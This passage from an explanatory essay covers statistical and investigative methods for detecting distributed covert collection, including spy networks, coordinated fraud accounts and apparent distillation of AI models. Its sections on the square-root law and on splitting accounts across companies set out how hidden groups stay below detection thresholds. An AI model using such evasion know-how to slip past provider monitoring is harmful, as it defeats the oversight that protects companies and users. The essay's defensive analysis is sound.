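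Adding up all million scores would give a combined score of only 2.0. Looking for the highest score would not help much either, since the highest honest score in a million is usually near 4.9 and only about two of the thousand collectors would exceed it. The best evidence comes from accounts whose scores are unusual but not extreme.

A value of 4.7 is strong evidence that a group exists, but it doesn't identify the members. More than three-quarters of the accounts above the 3.5 cut-off are honest. Donoho and Jin similarly distinguish the conditions in which an analyst can detect a group from the narrower conditions in which the analyst can also estimate how far its members deviate.

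They also worked out when detection is possible at all. They write the share of collectors as n^(−β), so a larger β means that collectors are rarer, and the deviation of each collector as √(2r × ln n). In a very large population, detection is possible only if r is greater than:

- β − 1/2, if β is between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between 3/4 and 1

Below this boundary every test fails, even if its designer knows exactly how many collectors there are and how far they deviate. Higher criticism works above the boundary without that information.

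For 100 collectors in a million accounts, β is 2/3 and the boundary is r = 1/6, a deviation of about 2.15 standard deviations. That figure is too optimistic for a population of this size, because at 2.15 the expected value of HC is at most about 0.6 at any cut-off, which is too small to notice. If each collector deviated by 3 standard deviations, about seven of them would score above 4.5, compared with only three or four honest accounts by chance. Donoho and Jin acknowledge that detection near the boundary can require enormous samples, and they leave open whether their suggested uses, such as finding covert radio signals, are realistic.

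### A hundred collectors among a million people

Rarity causes an even more serious problem when investigators move from detecting a group to accusing individuals. The base rate is the share of a population that really is collecting, before anyone applies a test. Suppose a million people include 100 collectors, and a test flags 99 percent of the collectors and only 1 percent of everyone else:

- True alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
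- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Of the 10,098 people flagged, fewer than 1 percent are collectors. Still, the test has raised the chance that a flagged person is a collector from one in 10,000 to about one in 100. That might justify a discreet look at records the investigator already holds, but not an interrogation. The false alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,000 for half of the flagged people to be collectors.

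A second test with the same accuracy would leave 98 collectors and about 100 innocent people, which is far better. But that works only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. If both respond to frequent foreign travel, the second will flag many of the same innocent travellers again. (The same arithmetic explains why ancestry was such a poor reason to suspect Chinese American scientists.)

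### The argument over predictive data mining

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials considered searching large databases for people whose behaviour fitted a pattern of terrorist planning. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), IBM scientist Jeff Jonas and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that this would not work.

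The first of their two reasons was that major terrorist attacks are rare and each is different, so there is no reliable pattern to learn, whereas a company looking for credit card fraud can learn from many thousands of known cases a year. Searching for any unusual behaviour is also unreliable, because almost everyone is unusual in some way and a terrorist can try to act normally. The second reason was the base rate. Even a system with 99 percent accuracy would flag about three million of 300 million Americans. A shop can tolerate being wrong about more than 90 percent of the people it sends advertisements to, because each mistake wastes perhaps a dollar, but a wrong lead in a terrorism case wastes an investigator's time and puts an innocent person under surveillance.

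Their best example is Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint. Soon after the attacks, he searched his records for people with characteristics he thought might suggest links to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. He eventually listed 1,200 people as the biggest threats. Five were hijackers who had died in the attacks. The other 1,195 were not, even though Asher already knew what the hijackers had done when he made the list.

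Taipale (2007) answered them the next month in testimony to the U.S. Senate. He argued that counterterrorism needed predictive tools and that technical controls, such as tamper-proof audit records, could help protect privacy. Harper (2007), testifying the same day, said that false alarms would expose people to investigation for lawful behaviour.

Jonas and Harper are right about searching a whole population for a rare kind of person, and most spies are at least that rare. Their argument applies less well to a company looking for coordinated accounts. The company may have thousands of known fraudulent accounts to learn from, and a false alarm may only mean an extra identity check for the customer. The company also does not need a profile of a typical collector, because it can compare the accounts with one another.

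### Following links from a known case

Jonas and Harper's alternative was to start with a known suspect and follow his connections. In August 2001 the FBI began looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two al-Qaeda members who had entered the United States. Al-Hazmi was listed in the San Diego telephone book and had registered a car. He and another hijacker booked their flights with the same address and Visa card. A third man had used the frequent flyer number, address and card of Mohamed Atta, who led the attacks. Jonas and Harper concede that these links are easy to see in hindsight, but an investigator who had found al-Hazmi could have followed many of them at the time.

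Link analysis is a systematic way to find a pattern across many weak signals. An investigator draws each person, account, address or payment card as a point and joins two points if a record connects them, then looks for paths from a known case to others.

Starting from a known case avoids much of the base-rate problem. Suppose a caught collector's unusual connections lead to 200 people, of whom 20 are also collectors. The same test that gave 99 true and 9,999 false alarms now gives about 20 true and two false ones, because collectors make up a much larger share of the people tested.

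That advantage disappears if the investigator follows every connection. A person with 50 contacts, each of whom has another 50, is two steps away from as many as 2,500 people, nearly all of them innocent. Rarer links are more useful, so two people who share a payment card are worth investigating, but two who use the same airline are not.

The same reasoning applies to how many shared features are enough to identify a relay network. Suppose 1,000 of ten million routers belong to one. All 1,000 have a certain port open and an odd digital certificate. Among the other routers, one in 100 has the open port, which is about 100,000 routers, and one in 1,000 has the certificate. If the two features are independent, only about 100 of the other routers have both, so about ten in every 11 matches belong to the network. But if one manufacturer ships routers with both features, as many as 10,000 other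 routers could match. When two features have the same innocent cause, finding both is little more evidence than finding one.

Some programs look for groups whose members are all closely connected. *Network Detection Theory and Performance* (2013) points out that covert networks are unlikely to look like this, because they tend to consist of loosely connected cells. A search for dense clusters may therefore find ordinary groups, such as families and football clubs, before it finds a spy network.

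### Accounts that act at the same time

Online, the only link between two collectors may be that they do the same things at the same time. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system built by researchers at Duke University and Facebook who had noticed that malicious accounts on social networks usually act in loose synchrony. SynchroTrap groups accounts by how similar their actions are and picks out large groups that act alike at about the same time over a sustained period.

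One common measure of similarity divides the number of matching actions by the total number of distinct actions the two accounts took. Suppose two accounts each make 40 requests, and 30 of these match in content and timing. Together they made 50 distinct requests, so their similarity is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6. Two unrelated customers who also made 40 requests each, with two matching, would score 2 ÷ 78, or about 0.03.

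Chance similarities are still a problem because there are so many pairs. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so if only one honest pair in a million looked alike on a given day, there would still be about 500,000 such pairs. Similarity across large groups and long periods is stronger evidence, because two strangers may ask similar questions one morning, but 500 strangers are very unlikely to do so every day for a month.

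Honest people sometimes act together too. Three hundred students may send an AI model the same exercise the evening before it is due, and a company's staff may all start work at nine. A defender can often recognise such groups, for example because the students' activity has nothing in common after term ends, but a system that automatically banned every synchronised group would also ban the students.

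SynchroTrap is more than ten years old and was designed to stop spam and fake ratings rather than espionage. Anthropic used the same kind of evidence in 2026 when it cited synchronised requests from the accounts it linked to DeepSeek. AI companies have published little about how well their detection methods work, which is understandable because distillers would read anything they published. As a result, outsiders can't judge how often those methods flag honest customers.

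### The square-root law

The pooling formula also implies a limit on how much a hidden group can take if somebody watches all its accounts. To stay unnoticed, the group must keep its combined score, d√N, below a fixed level. With 100 times as many accounts, √N is ten times as large, so each account can deviate only a tenth as much. If deviation is proportional to what an account takes, 100 times as many accounts can take only ten times as much in total.

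Researchers who study hidden communication call this the square-root law. In *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, Ker (2010) states that in steganography, once there is a lot of cover material, making it 100 times larger lets the sender safely hide a message only about ten times as long. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved a version for radio in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. A sender transmits so quietly that her signal resembles background noise, while a warden listens. If she can use the channel n times, she can safely send a number of bits that grows with √n. If she tries to send more, then as n grows, either the warden becomes almost certain to detect her or the receiver cannot read the message reliably.

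The law assumes that the warden knows what normal noise looks like and that hiding a message changes something he can measure. The sender and receiver also normally need to share a secret beforehand. Ker points out that someone who could imitate ordinary material perfectly would escape the law, though he questions whether anyone could know a real source that well. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) explains that the limit also relaxes when the warden is unsure how strong the normal noise is. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) gives an example of a channel that carries messages in the timing of a queue, where the law need not hold.

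The law applies to espionage only by analogy. A Belgian who watched trains from her own window may have behaved just like her neighbours. If so, the Germans had no deviation to add up and did better by looking for couriers. The analogy fits online accounts more closely, provided one organisation sees all of them and knows well how honest customers behave. An AI company with poor records of normal use loses much of this advantage.

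### Secrecy against efficiency

People in a network also have to communicate, which creates a different limit. In *The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks* (2008), Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers used game theory to ask which structure best balances secrecy and efficiency. One simple way to combine the two is to multiply them, as *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes.

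Take a network of ten people. Its efficiency is the number of pairs, 45, divided by the total number of steps that messages between those pairs must travel. If everyone talks directly to everyone else, this is 45 ÷ 45, or 1. If everyone talks only to one central person, it is 45 ÷ 81, or 0.56. Secrecy is the share of the network that is likely to stay hidden after the police catch one member at random, when each of that member's contacts has a certain chance of exposure. Multiplying the two gives:

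| Structure | 10% chance of exposure per contact | 90% chance of exposure per contact |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone talks to everyone | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Everyone talks to one central person | 0.49 | 0.41 |

Open contact is better than a central contact when the police can rarely trace communications, and worse when they often can. Lindelauf and colleagues reached the same general conclusion, but they also considered a network in which a central person is more likely to be exposed. The best structure then consists of cells, which is closer to La Dame Blanche than to Frankignoul's network, where everything went through one man and one tram.

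A follow-up, *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* (2009), found that networks that balance secrecy and information well also cope well with the capture of their best-connected members. If so, arresting the most prominent members may achieve less than investigators hope.

These models describe what a careful coordinator would choose, but real coordinators are often careless. Many of Russia's recruits, for example, knew one another. Evidence to test the models is also scarce. *In the Shadow of Silence* (2025), a study of missing data on covert networks, warns that researchers cannot survey such networks directly and depend on what several observers noticed, censored and interpreted. Cells that look separate may have connections that nobody recorded.

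### Planted information

An investigator can plant a trace instead of waiting for one to appear. Suppose a shipyard sends a memo to five departments, with a different launch date in each copy. If a foreign navy's message later mentions the date that only the paint shop received, the leak probably came from the paint shop's copy. Counterintelligence officers call this a barium meal, after the liquid that makes the gut visible on an X-ray. It is also known as a canary trap.

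The copies can differ by much less than a date. If a document has ten places where either of two phrases would do, it has 2^10, or 1,024, possible versions, enough to give every reader in a large office a unique copy.

A security officer can also plant a decoy, a file that nobody needs, in an archive and wait to see who opens it. This can work even when collectors are very rare. Suppose 100 of an archive's million users are collectors. If half of them open the decoy, but only one in a million honest users does so by accident, it would produce about 50 true alarms and one false one. Real decoys are rarely this accurate, because honest people are curious and search programs open files automatically.

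Planted information identifies the copy or account a leak came from, but not necessarily a guilty person. A painter may have mentioned the launch date to his brother-in-law or left the memo on a train. False information can also mislead honest staff, so it is better to change a detail that nobody will act on.

### Informants and defectors

To pool weak signals, an investigator needs to know which collectors belong together, and somebody inside the operation can tell them. Larger operations have more people who might inform. If 300 collectors each have an independent 1 percent chance of going to the authorities, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent.

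Compartmentation limits what most collectors could reveal, but a collector's phone and payment records still give investigators a starting point for link analysis. A defector who worked where the collected intelligence was combined, like Vetrov in the Farewell case, can expose hundreds of people at once.

Informants may also lie to get money or a visa, to hurt a rival, or because the other side sent them. But an informant who is right only half the time is far more useful than a test whose alarms are right 1 percent of the time, as long as investigators check what he says before acting on it.

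An operation run through accounts has far fewer potential informants, perhaps only the handful of engineers who run them.

### Sharing records, and the limits on it

A coordinator who divides the work among organisations can keep each of them from seeing enough to be suspicious. Suppose 2,500 accounts each deviate from normal by 0.08 standard deviations. Their combined score is 4, which would occur by chance about once in 30,000 times. If four AI companies each see a quarter of the accounts, each company's score is only 2, which would occur by chance about once in 44 times, too often for any of them to act on.

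Government agencies can have the same problem within a single country. Jonas and Harper write that the CIA learned in March 2000 that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but did not tell the FBI or the State Department. Al-Mihdhar later obtained a new visa and flew to New York in July 2001. When the FBI started looking for him, confusion about whether criminal investigators could use information from intelligence channels delayed the search. The bureau assigned the search to one agent, who had never worked on a terrorism lead, and gave him 30 days to open a case.

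They also give a hypothetical example of what good sharing could achieve. An informant in Europe reports that a man visited Afghanistan in 2001, business records in Texas show that he later took scuba lessons, and a computer captured in Pakistan shows that al-Qaeda plans to use divers against cruise ships. Each fact is weak alone, but together they justify an investigation, though an innocent tourist could fit the first two. A distributed spy operation combines facts in the same way.

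The simplest way to share would be to put everything in one database, but it would hold the private records of millions of people who have done nothing wrong, and officials could use those records for other purposes. It would also be an excellent target for spies, who would find the information already collected and combined. Congress cut off funding for the Pentagon's Total Information Awareness programme in 2003 because of privacy concerns. A year later the Government Accountability Office still found 14 data-mining programmes, planned or running, meant to analyse intelligence or detect terrorism, and ten of them used personal information.

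Organisations can often share much less. An AI company could ask its competitors whether any of their banned accounts used a particular payment card, without showing them any conversations. Organisations can also exchange scrambled versions of such identifiers, so that each learns only which ones they both hold. Simple scrambling protects phone numbers poorly, because someone can scramble every possible number and compare the results, but stronger cryptographic methods exist. Recording every search, as Taipale proposed, would not stop an official from looking up a neighbour, but it would make the official easier to catch.

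A rule that allows sharing only when there is already a specific reason for suspicion protects privacy best, but under it four companies with scores of 2 might never compare them. A reasonable compromise would be to share group totals first and identify individual accounts only if the combined total is very unusual.

### Laws against splitting bank deposits

Banking law has dealt with a similar evasion for decades. American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000. Somebody with $27,000 could avoid a report by making three deposits of $9,000, so in 1986 Congress made it a crime to split a transaction for that purpose, a practice known as structuring. Banks must also add up the cash deposits they know were made by or for one person on the same day.

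Splitting the deposits is itself the offence, so a prosecutor has to prove that the depositor meant to avoid the report, but not that the money came from a crime. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the depositor also had to know that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year.

The law lets investigators act before they understand the whole scheme. It has also harmed people who had done nothing else wrong. A restaurant may deposit $9,000 at a time because its insurance covers no more than that, but in the bank's records this looks the same as evasion. In 2019, after complaints that the tax authorities had seized the savings of small businesses, Congress limited such seizures to cases where the money came from an illegal source or the depositor was hiding another crime.

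A similar law against dividing up espionage would be much harder to write. A bank can add deposits together because money has a unit, but nobody can say how many photographs of an airfield add up to a secret. It is reasonable to punish people for deliberately staying below the reporting limit because that limit is public, whereas detection thresholds are usually secret. Intent is also a problem, because unwitting collectors, unlike people who split deposits, may not know that anyone else has a share of the work.

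The comparison works best for online accounts. A company can publish a limit on use, forbid customers to open extra accounts to get around it, and close those accounts without proving why the customer wanted the answers. The US Freedom of Information Act has a similar rule for federal records. An agency may combine related requests from people acting together if it reasonably believes they are really a single request. This gives the agency more time to answer but no right to refuse. If 168 people each asked for the readiness rating of one Army unit, officials could treat the requests as one, but they would still need a separate legal reason to keep the ratings secret.
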